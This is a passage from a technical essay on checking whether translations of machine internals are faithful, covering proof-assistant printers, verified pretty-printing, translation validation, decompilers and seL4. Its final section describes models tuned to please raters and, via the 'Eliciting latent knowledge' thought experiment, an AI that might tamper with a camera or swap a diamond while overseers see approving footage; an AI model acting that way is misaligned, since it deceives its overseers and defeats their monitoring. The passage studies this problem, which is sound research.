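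Readable code would only partly close this gap. A programmer who could read every internal program would understand why the last-name program succeeds where the general procedure fails, but she would still need to know what limits the user had set and how fast the machine was. For a particular query, Cyc's tools may help more. The inference browser shows which rules and facts the engine used and which contexts it could draw on, even for queries that failed. A user who suspects Cyc stopped too early can also rerun the query with a higher limit and see whether the answer changes.

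### Proofs too long to print

Cyc can list the items that support an answer it returns. Cycorp calls this list a justification, but it records how Cyc reached the answer and doesn't explain why the rules in it are sensible. Some items are ordinary statements. Others are heuristic-level (HL) supports, which stand in for reasoning that would be impractical or impossible to write out. A single HL support can represent thousands or millions of separate justifications.

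A small hierarchy can produce numbers like these. Suppose it has one specific category at the bottom, one general category at the top, and 20 layers of two categories each in between. Each category belongs directly to every category in the layer above. This takes only 80 statements of the form "every A is a B". But a route from bottom to top can pass through either category in each of the 20 layers, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, routes. Each route is a complete proof that the bottom category belongs to the top one.

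Leaving out a million proofs like these does most readers no harm. One route of 21 statements shows that the conclusion follows, and a person can check it in a few minutes. Someone who wants to know what would have to change before Cyc dropped the conclusion needs more than one route, because deleting a statement from it may leave thousands of other routes intact. If Cyc reports that one category does not belong to another because it found no route, it has no proof to print, and the reader has to trust the search program or search the hierarchy independently.

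Not every HL support can be written out as statements, even in principle. Cycorp guarantees that some supports eventually rest on statements alone, but it doesn't guarantee this for all of them. For example, a calculated result may depend on program code, so a faithful rendering would have to identify the calculation and explain what it does. Printing only the result, as if it were a stored fact, would hide the calculation, which could be wrong.

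### Cyc today

Cyc's heuristic level has grown from about 20 special-purpose inference modules in 1994 to more than 1,100 "inference engines" advertised on Cycorp's website in January 2026. The knowledge base grew from about a million statements in 1995 to more than 2.2 million in 2006, when Matuszek and colleagues counted over 250,000 terms. An essay on Cyc's history at neonvagabond.xyz gives a later figure of roughly 30 million statements, which it says took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

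Cycorp still sells Cyc to businesses, and tells them that Cyc's formal language can express anything they can say in English. Independent researchers have less access than they used to. OpenCyc was no longer available by 2017, and by the end of 2019 Cycorp had stopped supporting ResearchCyc, a fuller version that it had licensed to research groups for free. The inference engine's code is proprietary. Several entries in the company's public glossary, including the one on the inference engine, end with a section that only Cycorp employees can read.

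## When is a rendering faithful?

A computer can store 5 - (3 - 1) as a tree with a minus sign at the top, 5 on the left branch and the subtraction 3 - 1 on the right. It computes 3 from this tree. If the display code writes out the numbers and signs in order but omits the brackets, the screen shows `5 - 3 - 1`. People normally group subtractions from the left, so they will calculate 5 - 3 = 2 and then 2 - 1 = 1. They get the wrong answer even though every character on the screen comes from the tree.

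One way to test the printer is to feed its text back into the system. A parser that groups from the left would build a different tree, the one for (5 - 3) - 1, and expose the fault. But the programmer might have written a parser that groups from the right, as the programming language APL does. That parser turns `5 - 3 - 1` back into the original tree, so the test passes even though the reader still gets 1. The test only checks whether the printer and parser use the same conventions, and the reader may use different ones.

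### Four criteria

Call the internal expression i, the renderer r and the parser p. Then r(i) is the text on the screen, and p(t) is the expression that the parser builds from a text t. One could require any of the following:

- The round trip: p(r(i)) = i for every expression i.
- Sameness of meaning: h(r(i)) = s(i), where s(i) is what the expression means in the system's operation and h(t) is what a reader takes the text t to mean.
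- Completeness: two systems with the same rendering always behave in the same way.
- Accuracy about steps: if the rendering describes a piece of reasoning, the system actually took the steps it describes.

So far, "faithful" has meant sameness of meaning, but the argument for translation also needs completeness, because its second premise is about everything the system contains and does. The round trip is attractive mainly because a program can run it on millions of expressions overnight. No program can check sameness of meaning this way, because h depends on the reader. For example, an APL programmer might well read `5 - 3 - 1` as 3.

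The round trip guarantees that two different expressions never share a text, since p would have to turn that one text into both. It doesn't guarantee that the text means the same as the expression, as the subtraction example shows. A rendering can also preserve meaning but fail the round trip. Suppose a printer writes both (2 + 3) + 4 and 2 + (3 + 4) as `2 + 3 + 4`. The parser can return only one of the two trees, but the reader gets 9 either way. Similarly, Cyc's translation back into readable sentences guarantees only a logically equivalent sentence.

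The missing brackets are harmless here only because the numbers are whole. Most computers round decimal fractions after each operation, so in Python (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Whether a printer can drop the brackets therefore depends on the kind of arithmetic the system does.

A rendering can pass both of these tests and still be incomplete. A calendar program might store the leap-year rules about 400, 100 and 4 as separate statements and use the first one that applies. If it tries them in that order, 1900 is not a leap year, but it becomes one if the program tries the rule about 4 first. A printer that lists the rules alphabetically produces the same text for both versions. Each sentence means what its rule means, and a parser could restore each rule exactly, but the reader can't tell what the program will do with 1900. MYCIN's English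 was incomplete in the same way, because raising the certainty threshold from .2 to .5 would not have changed the sentences.

A printout of all the numbers stored in a rule base, including its settings, can be complete and can be converted back into the same rule base, yet mean nothing to a physician.

A description of reasoning, unlike a description of a single expression, can misreport the steps a system took even when every statement in it is true. For example, a system might evaluate 5 - (3 - 1) by computing 3 - 1 = 2 and then 5 - 2 = 3, but display "5 - 3 = 2, and 2 + 1 = 3" when asked how it did so. Both displayed equations are true and the result is right, but the system never added anything. A reader of that explanation would wrongly expect the system to give a wrong answer if its addition circuit were broken.

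### Two questions about a proof

Researchers have studied faithful display most precisely in proof assistants, programs that check mathematical proofs step by step against the rules of a formal logic. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, imagines that someone hands over computer files and calls them a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pollack thinks the recipient should ask separately whether the files contain a proof and what they prove.

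A machine can check whether a purported proof is a proof. The recipient can use a small program that only verifies that each step follows by a rule of the logic. She can then read and understand the checker instead of the proof, which will usually be far too long to read. This saves effort only if the checker is shorter than the proof. Pollack recalls J Moore saying that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe everything the early prover NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than the proofs put together.

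The recipient has to judge for herself whether the formal theorem is Fermat's, because no machine can compare a formal statement with an idea in people's heads. She has to read the statement, every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, and any assumptions on which the proof still rests. She can skip the intermediate results, since the checker has verified them. The checker can print the parts she needs, but she has to trust it to list every assumption, because she can't search the whole proof for others.

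The recipient reads a string of characters, while the checker works on the stored form, which is a tree. Pollack argues that if people don't understand how the two are related, they can't believe anything the checker reports, however reliable it is on the trees. He adds that people often overlook this with a popular design in which every theorem has to pass through a small, carefully written kernel, and treat the kernel as the only part that matters. His remedy is an official syntax that the system can both parse and print, with a grammar simple enough to explain formally. Users can still have a more convenient notation for everyday work.

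*Towards self-verification of HOL Light* describes progress towards proving the kernel of HOL Light, a proof assistant, correct. The kernel is only about 400 lines, and the paper notes that these are all one needs to verify if one accepts that the interface to the kernel is correct. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, counts about 2,300 lines in HOL Light's core system, which includes the parser and the printer. So a proof about the kernel leaves out code that every reader of a theorem depends on.

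### How a true theorem can look false

Wiedijk named the problem in *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012). Kubota, who developed the proof checker R0, explains that a system is Pollack-consistent if it can make the round trip of correctly parsing the formulas it has printed. According to Adams, Wiedijk found examples of ambiguous or misleading display in HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar, the four proof assistants most prominent in mathematics at the time.

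Adams gives an example of his own for HOL Light. The system prints "for every y" as `!y.` and "there is an x" as `?x.`, and it lets a user's program create a variable with any name at all. The example takes four steps:

1. Create a variable named `x` that stands for a natural number.
2. Create a second variable for a natural number, and give it the five-character name `!y. y`.
3. Prove that the second variable equals itself, which is true of anything.
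4. Conclude that there is an x that the second variable equals.

The conclusion is correct and almost empty, since any number is equal to some number, namely itself. But HOL Light prints the second variable's name in the middle of the formula and displays

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

The mark at the left indicates a proved theorem. A mathematician would read the line as "There is an x such that every y equals x", which would mean that only one number exists. The error is in the display, not the kernel.

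The round trip catches this trick. The parser reads `!y.` as "for every y" and builds the false formula instead of the one the printer started from. The round trip rules out printing two different expressions as the same text.

Such a name could arise by accident, even though nobody would choose one innocently. Users of HOL Light write their own programs to automate parts of a proof, and Adams warns that a carelessly written one could generate irregular names. Those names could then end up in the final theorem or a definition it depends on.

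HOL Light's printer can also mislead readers when the names are ordinary. Each variable has a type, which fixes the collection of things it ranges over, but the printer never shows types. If a collection has exactly one member, it's easy to prove that any x and y in it are equal. Printed without the type, the theorem becomes "For every x and y, x = y", and the reader may think that all things are equal.

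Adams also shows a case where the display is right but the theorem is wrong. HOL Light identifies the constant for truth by its stored name, `T`. In the versions he examined, a user's program could briefly change that letter to `F`, pass the theorem "true" through the kernel as if it were "false", and change the letter back. The system then holds the theorem `|- F` and displays it accurately. The kernel compares names when it applies its rules, so `T` is not a label in MYCIN's sense, though it looks like one. A faithful printer is still useful here because it shows the reader what the faulty system holds, but it does not repair the fault.

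Printing everything would remove the ambiguity. Adams prints a small formula in HOL Light's ordinary notation and then in full, with all its types and brackets. The same treatment of another formula looks like this:

```
!(m:num) n. m + n = n + m

((!):(num->bool)->bool)
 (\(m:num).
   ((!):(num->bool)->bool)
    (\(n:num).
      ((=):num->num->bool)
       (((+):num->num->num) (m:num) (n:num))
       (((+):num->num->num) (n:num) (m:num))))
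```

Both versions mean that two numbers have the same sum in either order. Adams thinks that auditors need the short form, because the long one would slow them down and cause new mistakes by making them focus on working out a formula's structure instead of checking whether it is the right formula. Completeness can therefore work against the third premise, that people can understand the rendering. As a compromise, the printer in HOL Zero, a proof assistant Adams wrote, adds only as many types as the text needs to be unambiguous.

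### A printer that swaps true and false

Adams does not think the round trip is enough. In a 2017 message that Kubota forwarded to a mailing list, he points out that a system could print something wrongly and then make the matching mistake when parsing it. His example is a system that prints "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", and swaps them back when reading. He calls the missing property faithfulness.

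A line of algebra shows why the swap gets through. Let w be the operation that exchanges the two constants in a tree. The deceptive printer applies w and then prints correctly, and the deceptive parser parses correctly and then applies w. If the correct pair passes the round trip, the deceptive pair gives

w(p(r(w(i)))) = w(w(i)) = i,

because exchanging two things twice puts them back where they were.

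Any reshuffling of the names passes the round-trip test, as long as the parser undoes it. If a rule base has ten names for organisms, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign them to the ten symbols, and all of them pass even though only one is right. The test can establish that different symbols have different labels, but it provides no evidence that any label is correct.

Kubota demonstrated the swap in R0, where `T`, the symbol for truth, is shorthand for an expression meaning roughly that equality equals itself. He stored the expression under a new name and had R0 print it, which gave `T`. He then deleted the shorthands and gave the name `F` to the same expression, and R0 printed the stored expression as `F`. This worked only because he had turned on an option that lets users remove definitions. In its normal mode, R0 reports an error instead.

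R0 otherwise makes fuller use of the round trip than most systems. According to Kubota, it can read back whole printed proofs as well as single formulas. Its standard test runs through all the proofs twice, using the first run's output as the second run's input. The test stops if a proof fails or the two outputs differ, so it would also fail to detect a consistent swap of names.

Somebody would soon notice a prover that displayed "false" as a theorem, but in some subjects swapped words could go unnoticed. Suppose a program about plane geometry prints "left" for "right" and "right" for "left" throughout. The mirror image of a correct theorem is also correct, so every theorem on the screen would still be true, and a mathematician could read them for years without finding an error. The fault would appear only when someone used the program for something outside geometry, such as steering a vehicle.

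### Reading half a million lines, or the result

The case for reading source code looks weakest in very large proofs. The Kepler conjecture of 1611 states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Tom Hales announced a proof in 1998. After five years its referees had found no error but were only "99% certain" it was correct, so in 2003 Hales began the Flyspeck project to have computers check it. The project finished in 2014 and took about 20 person-years of work.

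The main part of Flyspeck consists of around 450,000 lines of proof script. A script is readable code, but it is a set of instructions for finding a proof, as Pollack describes it, rather than the proof itself. A single line may tell the system to settle a piece of algebra by whatever method works. According to Adams, HOL Light carried out about 1.3 billion primitive steps, or nearly 3,000 for each line. Some provers can write the steps out as a proof object, which another program can check. A proof object is a fully accurate account of what the system did, but a person reading one step a second without a break would need 41 years to finish a proof of that size.

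Mathematicians don't need a rendering to match the steps the system took, because any valid proof is a good reason to believe a theorem. Adams would let an auditor correct small mistakes, fill gaps or rebuild the proof in another system. Accuracy about steps matters much more when people want to know why a system treated someone as it did. A lender can't justify refusing a loan by citing a rule the system didn't use, even if that rule would have led to the same refusal.

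Adams, a specialist in checking proofs, advises auditors to examine the prover's final state: the theorems, definitions and axioms it holds after the scripts have run. To find out whether anyone has added an axiom, for example, it is better to print the system's list of axioms than to search the scripts for suspicious lines. An auditor who works this way also has to trust only the printer, not the parser that read the scripts. So for a proof on this scale, Adams prefers a rendering to the text that people wrote.

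He makes exceptions where the state is incomplete. HOL Light doesn't record how users have defined new types, so the auditor has to look for those definitions in the scripts. The trick with the letters `T` and `F` leaves no trace in the final state either, and the lines that perform it could be anywhere in the scripts.

The theorem at the end of Flyspeck's main part shows how much can depend on a short text:

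```
|- import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The sign `/\` means "and", and `==>` means "implies". HOL Light has proved the conjecture here only on two conditions, which a hurried reader who looks only at the last name will miss. The project established one condition using a program generated in Isabelle, and the other in some 600 separate HOL Light sessions that took about 5,000 hours of processing. The line would also look the same if the team had defined `the_kepler_conjecture` as 1 + 1 = 2, so Pollack's recipient has to read that definition and every definition it depends on.

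### Proofs that arrive from a machine

AI systems now write proofs for Lean, another widely used proof assistant, so the person who receives a proof may know nothing about how the system arrived at it. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem and shows whether the proof uses `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept a statement without a proof. This helps the person check whether there is a proof. Lean can also display a formula in full, including hidden arguments and types.

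These commands don't establish what the theorem means. Lean lets users define new notation, so a submitted file could contain the exact line the recipient asked for but redefine one of its symbols further up. Instead of relying on the submitted statement, she can write her own in a separate file, using only definitions she trusts and leaving the proof blank. A program then compares the internal form of her statement with that of the theorem the AI system proved, along with every definition that either one uses. If they match and the list of axioms contains nothing unexpected, the submission proves what she wrote.

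With this comparison, the recipient no longer relies on the printer, so tricks like naming a variable `!y. y` can't fool her. She relies instead on the parser, as programmers do when they write source code, and on her own understanding of what she typed.

That understanding can be wrong. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with nothing below 0, and subtraction on them stops at 0, so 3 - 5 is 0. Suppose a bank wants a proof that no account in its software can be overdrawn, and an employee writes

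```
0 ≤ deposits - withdrawals
```

with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof at once, because no natural number is less than 0. The theorem would hold even if the software let customers withdraw a million times what they had paid in. Someone who knows Lean's conventions may spot the mistake. To the bank's manager, the minus sign means ordinary subtraction, so for her the display fails the test of sameness of meaning, although it passes the round trip and hides nothing.

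### The statement and the idea

A reader can also understand every symbol correctly and still have the wrong theorem. To state the Kepler conjecture formally, someone has to define a packing. One natural way is to give each sphere a radius of 1 and require the centres to be at least 2 apart, so that no two spheres overlap. If someone types 3 instead of 2, the theorem that no packing fills more than 74% of space is still true, but a student could prove it. Spheres of radius 1.5 around the same centres would not overlap either, so the original spheres can fill at most (1/1.5)³ = 8/27 of the space, or about 30%. The printer, the parser and the kernel would all work correctly, but the result would not be the theorem that took four centuries to prove.

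Adams lists this among the main risks in large formal proofs, since the mistake may be in a definition several levels below the statement that people read. Kubota separates it from faults in the kernel, printer and parser, and treats it as a question of whether the formal text corresponds to the concept or real thing that people had in mind. Pollack expects the gap to narrow only in a distant future in which mathematicians work formally from the start. They would then state new conjectures using definitions that everyone had already accepted, and nobody would need to ask whether a string of symbols was really Fermat's theorem.

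Readable code does not protect against this error. The faulty definition of a packing would have the same 3 in the script as on the screen, and a reader of either would have to know that the number should be 2 to catch the mistake.

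## How can anyone check that a translation is accurate?

If a printer drops the brackets from 5 - (3 - 1), someone can find the mistake by comparing the text with the stored tree. Most readers can't do this because they can't read the tree, which is why they need the printer. The people who build the translator have to check it for them. They can prove in advance that the translator is always right, check each translation as it comes out, make the translator produce a proof with every translation, or compare the results of running the original and the translation on the same inputs. Each method still relies on something else being correct, but that may be much smaller than the translator or better tested.

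### What no checker can do

No program can correctly decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two behave alike. Someone with such a checker could find out whether any program P ever finishes by comparing a program that runs P, throws away its output and prints 0 with a program that just prints 0. The two behave alike exactly when P finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that whether a program finishes is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question for every P.

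There is also no program that can determine, for every pair of sentences in predicate logic, whether the two are equivalent. Cyc's canonicalizer therefore can't always turn logically equivalent sentences into the same stored sentence, although Cycorp claims it does. If it did, anyone could find out whether two sentences are equivalent by entering both and comparing what Cyc stored. Presumably the canonicalizer handles only the equivalences its programmers provided for, such as a change in the order of conditions.

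Neither result rules out checking a particular translator. A checker can be reliable even if it sometimes rejects a correct translation, as long as it never accepts a wrong one. The builders can also restrict the translator to outputs that are easy to check. For example, comparing two finite trees node by node always finishes, so a computer can complete the round trip for any stored statement if the printer and parser also finish. Renderings of running programs are harder to check because two very different texts can describe the same behaviour.

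### Proving the printer correct

*Correct-by-Construction Pretty-Printing* (Danielsson, 2013) describes a library for writing pretty-printers, which are programs that turn values into text, choosing line breaks and indentation to fit the page. The programmer writes a grammar, which specifies which strings represent which values, and then a printer. The library is written in Agda, a programming language that can check proofs. Before the printer runs, Agda rejects it if it could print a value as a string that the grammar doesn't assign to that value.

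One of his examples is a grammar for subtractions of ones. An expression is either a term or an expression followed by a minus sign and a term. A term is either `1` or an expression in brackets. The tree for (1 - 1) - (1 - 1), which equals 0, has a subtraction on its right-hand side, and the grammar allows a subtraction there only in brackets. If the programmer forgets the brackets, Agda rejects the program, because it would print `1 - 1 - 1 - 1`, which equals -2.

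Danielsson writes x ∈ g · s for "the grammar g assigns the string s to the value x". He proved that for every value x,

x ∈ g · render(pretty(x)),

where `pretty` is the programmer's printer and `render` is the part of the library that chooses the line breaks. If the grammar is unambiguous, so that no string stands for two different values, it follows that parsing the text gives back x.

The programmer has to prove separately that the grammar is unambiguous. If she had written a looser grammar that allows any expression after the minus sign, `1 - 1 - 1` would stand for both (1 - 1) - 1 = -1 and 1 - (1 - 1) = 1. Agda would accept a printer that never writes brackets, because the grammar allows its output as a way of writing the value, but parsing that output would not always return the original value.

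The proof doesn't show that the printer uses the right words either. Danielsson's grammar for truth values pairs the value true with the string "true" and the value false with "false". If somebody swapped the two strings, his printer would write "false" for true without any change to its own code, because it takes its text from the grammar. Agda would accept the change, and the round trip would still succeed. Adams warned about this swap, and a machine-checked proof doesn't prevent it. People still have to read the grammar, though it is usually shorter than the printer and easier to understand.

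The proof also doesn't cover layout, and Danielsson doesn't promise that the output will be pretty. His grammars mostly treat spaces and line breaks alike, so a printer proved correct could still indent an exception under the wrong rule.

Compilers offer some evidence of how well such proofs work. Sewell, Myreen and Klein report in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* that a team of testers found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. The developers of one of these compilers, CompCert, had proved most of it correct. The testers found five defects in CompCert, all in the unproved front end that reads the source text. They tried hard to break its code generator but failed.

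Even so, Sewell and colleagues were not satisfied when they compiled seL4, an operating system kernel, with CompCert. CompCert's proof and the existing proof about seL4 rely on different formal accounts of what C programs mean, which might disagree, especially where the kernel's programmers had deliberately broken the C standard. A proof about a translator holds only under the formal definitions it uses for the two languages.

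### Checking one translation at a time

Another drawback of proving a translator correct is that developers must redo the proof whenever they change the translator. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman pointed out in *Translation Validation* (1998) that this discourages developers from improving it. They proposed checking every translation instead of proving the translator correct. A program called an analyser compares the source with the output. If the two match, the analyser writes a proof, and a separate, very simple program checks it. If they don't, the analyser produces a counterexample, a situation in which the output behaves differently from the source.

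Their example is a program in Signal, a language for control systems. It takes in a number, counts down to 1, and then takes in the next number. From the inputs 3 and 5 it produces 3, 2, 1, 5, 4 and so on. The source consists of three statements that hold at the same time, whereas the generated C code is a loop, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
last = 1
repeat forever:
    if last <= 1: n = read()
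    else:         n = last - 1
    write(n)
    last = n
```

The loop never ends, so nobody can compare complete runs. Instead, the analyser compares the two programs once in each pass, at a fixed point near the end of the loop. It must show that the programs agree at the start, and that if they agree before a pass, they also agree after it. Together, these two facts show that the programs agree however long they run. If the code generator had written `last < 1` by mistake, the loop would begin by writing 0 instead of reading the 3, which would be the counterexample.

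Pnueli and colleagues say there is no chance of automating this for arbitrary pairs of programs. It worked for them because their code generator always produces a loop with the same stages in the same order. The analyser can therefore locate the points of comparison and match the corresponding variables. The researchers expected a different translator to need a different analyser, and suggested that altering the translator might help by making the points of comparison easier to find.

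A user no longer has to trust the code generator or even the analyser, since the simple checker would reject a bad proof. But she still has to trust the checker, the mathematical descriptions of Signal and C it uses, and the definition of a correct translation.

### A proof with every output

For machine code, there may be no source code to compare with. Magnus Myreen and his colleagues developed a decompiler that turns machine code into a mathematical function and proves each time that the function is correct. The decompiler runs inside HOL4, a proof assistant, and uses a formal description of the processor.

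Sewell and colleagues illustrate it with a C function that returns the average of two whole numbers. The compiler turned it into three instructions for an ARM processor, with the machine code on the left:

```
e0810000   add r0, r1, r0    put the sum of r1 and r0 in r0
e1a000a0   lsr r0, r0, #1    move r0's binary digits one place to the right
e12fff1e   bx lr             return to the caller
```

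The names `r0` and `r1` stand for registers, small stores inside the processor, and shifting a binary number right by one digit halves it and drops any remainder. The decompiler works as follows:

1. It looks up each instruction in the description of the processor and proves a theorem about its effect. For `e0810000`, the theorem is that if r0 holds a and r1 holds b, then afterwards r0 holds b + a and the processor is at the next instruction.
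2. It works out the order in which the instructions can run. Here there is only one.
3. It joins the theorems, using the state after one instruction as the state before the next. The joined theorem is that r0 ends up holding b + a shifted right by one digit.
4. It reads the function off this theorem: `avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1`.

The joined theorem is called the certificate. Anything people later prove about `avg` also holds for the three instructions.

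The plus sign in this function means addition of 32-bit numbers, which starts again from 0 after 4,294,967,295. The function therefore gives the average of 3 billion and 3 billion as 852,516,352. The certificate is correct, and the function describes exactly what the processor does, but a reader who takes the plus sign for ordinary addition will expect the wrong results for large numbers.

In a second example from the same paper, such a rendering reveals an error in the readable source. The C function is supposed to average eight numbers, but the printed line divides their sum by 2, which is almost certainly a copying mistake left over from the two-number example. The machine code below it shifts the sum right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and the decompiled function ends in `>>> 3`. Someone who read only the C would expect the function to return 32 for eight eights, instead of 8.

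Loops need extra conditions. Myreen, Gordon and Slind, in *Decompilation into Logic*, take four instructions that add up the numbers in a list. On each pass the processor fetches a number from the address r2 + r3, adds it to r0, subtracts 4 from r3 and goes round again unless r3 is 0. In simplified notation, the decompiler produces

```
sum(ok, r0, r2, r3):
    ok = ok and (r2 + r3 is a valid address)
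    r0 = r0 + memory[r2 + r3]
    r3 = r3 - 4
    if r3 = 0: return (ok, r0)
    else:      return sum(ok, r0, r2, r3)
```

If r3 starts at 8 and the two numbers are 5 and 7, the function returns 12. If r3 starts at 6, repeatedly subtracting 4 never reaches 0, even when the register wraps round, so the loop never ends. The decompiler makes `ok` depend on the loop finishing as well as on the addresses. The certificate applies only when `ok` is true, so someone who uses the function without checking `ok` has no guarantee.

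Some programs fetch an address from memory and jump to it, and the decompiler may be unable to determine what code is there. In that case, Myreen and colleagues have the decompiler describe the code before and after the jump and leave a gap in between, so a reader can at least see which part is missing.

The method is reasonably fast. The improved decompiler took 56 seconds on a 1,352-instruction program that computes a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint), compared with almost an hour and a half for its predecessor. Evaluating the processor description took another 500 seconds.

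That description is the main thing a user still has to trust. Myreen, Slind and Gordon (2008), in *Machine-code verification for multiple architectures*, give its length as 7,800 lines for ARM, 4,500 for x86 and 2,100 for PowerPC. No proof shows that the current ARM description matches real chips, so its developers tested it extensively against them. Roessle, Verbeek and Ravindran, in *Formally Verified Big Step Semantics out of x86-64 Binaries*, later extended the approach to the processors in most desktop computers, with a tested description of 1,625 instructions.

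### From C to machine code in seL4

seL4 has about 9,500 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Earlier researchers had proved that the C does what the kernel's specification requires, in more than 200,000 lines of proof. A talk by Sewell and colleagues lists what that proof took for granted: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that manages it, the start-up code and virtual memory. They set out to remove the compiler from this list.

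They used Myreen's decompiler to turn the machine code into functions, then converted these and the C into graphs of simple steps. For each pair of functions, an SMT solver searched for an input that would make the two behave differently. An SMT solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or shows that there are none. Loops needed matching points, as in the countdown example, and the tool tried candidates until one worked. The first attempt worked for 33 of the 43 loops, but one loop took 84 attempts.

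The check was run on two versions of the seL4 kernel, both compiled with an unmodified gcc 4.5.1. At optimisation level 2, the usual setting for seL4, the compiler rearranges the code more heavily to make it faster.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not completed for other reasons | 26 | 62 |
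| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 h 23 min |

Decompiling took another six to eight hours. At level 1, the checks covered 90% of the pairs, including every function in the earlier proof. Of the 26 remaining pairs, 21 control the hardware directly, two contain such operations, and three contain nested loops. At level 2, the checks covered only 64%. Most of the 18 failures involved loops that the compiler had restructured so much that the tool couldn't find matching points. These failures don't mean that the compiler made a mistake. An organisation that wants the fuller guarantee has to run the level 1 kernel, which is 15 to 20% slower.

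The team also changed the kernel slightly to suit the check, replacing some data types so that the compiler could arrange them in memory in only one way, and rewriting two functions that their tools couldn't handle. They found no errors in the compiler, but they found small mismatches between the assumptions about C behind the compiler and those in the earlier proof.

People still have to trust several parts of the check. The team didn't prove that their program converts the decompiled functions into graphs correctly, and they didn't check the step that copies one function's code into another. They assumed that certain regions of memory are in the correct state when the kernel starts. They also relied on the SMT solvers, which are large programs built for speed. *Formal replay of translation validation for highly optimised c* describes work towards repeating the check inside Isabelle/HOL,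 so that people would no longer have to trust the solvers.

Despite these gaps, the check provides most of the assurance that Thompson's readers lacked. If a compromised compiler had put a back door into one of the 234 functions, the machine code would not have matched the C and the proof would have failed, unless the attacker had also compromised the proof tools. For those functions, the C that people wrote is also a checked translation of the machine code.

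### Running both on the same inputs

Developers of ordinary decompilers don't prove them correct, and testing is the usual way to find their errors. A tester can compile a C program, decompile the result, recompile the output, and run the original and recompiled programs on the same inputs. Any difference in the results points to an error somewhere in the chain, provided that the original program's behaviour doesn't depend on the compiler. Liu and Wang tested C decompilers for correctness in *How far we have come* (2020).

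Decompilers need such tests. *D-Helix*, by Zou, Khan and colleagues, reports that decompilers use hundreds of heuristic rules, that their developers have worked on readability and largely ignored correctness, and that the output is often inaccurate. Yang (2025) traced 64 known decompiler bugs to four factors. Bugs in handling individual machine instructions affected Ghidra, Radare2, Reko and RetDec, while bugs in a later stage that refines the code affected angr, Binary Ninja and RetDec. The problem therefore isn't confined to one product, but the count doesn't measure how likely a given line of decompiled code is to be wrong.

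The chance of catching an error by testing depends on the inputs. Suppose a decompiler rendered the three averaging instructions with ordinary addition. If the tester picks both numbers at random from the whole 32-bit range, about half of the pairs will have a sum over the limit and expose the fault almost immediately. If she tests only with people's ages, she will never find it, because the sums are too small. Suppose instead that the original program treats one particular 32-bit number differently from all others and the decompiled version leaves that case out. A million random tests would have only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that number. Zou and colleagues compare the programs symbolically, treating the input as an unknown and reasoning about all its values together.

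Comparing results also can't reveal a misleading label, since labels don't affect what a program computes. *DecompileBench* (2025) similarly criticizes automatic measures of readability, such as counts of lines and variables, for not measuring whether names are meaningful.

### What would this cost for a knowledge base?

For a system the size of MYCIN, people could check the translation themselves. If a physician and a programmer spent two minutes comparing each of its 500 rules with the English version, they would finish in about 17 hours.

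Cyc is different, but much of its translation would still take little work to check. At a thousandth of a second per round trip, a computer could process 30 million statements in a little over eight hours. A proof like Danielsson's that the printer is correct would depend on the number of sentence forms, not the number of statements, so it would still hold after Cycorp added another million statements in the same forms. The labels would take more work because only people can check them. At one minute for each of the 250,000 terms that Matuszek and colleagues counted in 2006, one person would need about two years, and someone would then have to check every new or altered label.

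None of this would establish how Cyc behaves, because its behavior also depends on about 1,100 special-purpose inference programs. To prove that these programs agree with the sentences people read, Cycorp would have to do the kind of work that went into seL4, for which researchers wrote about 21 lines of proof per line of C. If the inference programs averaged only 100 lines each, Cycorp would need about 2.3 million lines of proof at that ratio, and would have to revise part of the proof whenever a programmer changed one of the programs.

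Having each inference program produce a proof with its answer would take less work. The program that finds Jack's last name could list the steps from Jack to Ned to Tom, and a short checker could confirm each one against the stored facts. However, many of Cyc's conclusions hold only by default. To certify that Percy flies, the checker would also need evidence that Cyc contains no better argument against it, which a list of supporting steps can't provide.

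## What changes when the translator is a trained model?

People wrote the rules of every translator described so far, whereas a language model learns to translate from examples. It can handle expressions for which nobody wrote a pattern, and it is unlikely to produce anything as clumsy as "THE FEBRILE OF PATIENT-1 IS YES". In MYCIN, however, correcting one faulty TRANS fragment would have repaired the English of every rule that used it. When a language model writes a false sentence, a programmer has no such fragment to correct.

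Developers often tune language models to produce more of the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Suppose physicians who can't read the original Lisp rate two translations of a MYCIN condition, "The gram stain is negative" and "The certainty that the gram stain is negative exceeds .2". Many will prefer the first, which is smoother but less accurate. The model then learns to write translations that physicians approve of, and these are faithful only where physicians can tell whether they match the code.

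### Two reporters for one vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences may be too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera.

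The predictor must account for the tampering to predict the video correctly in such a case, so its internal state contains that information. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about that state in plain language. In this report's terms, the reporter is a translation layer that is trained rather than written by hand.

Christiano and colleagues make the problem precise by assuming that the predictor and the human who labels the training data both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows, where the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. One arrow might run from "a thief gets in" to "the diamond is gone", and a second from "the diamond is gone" to "the camera shows an empty pedestal". Given the values of some variables, one can calculate probabilities for the others.

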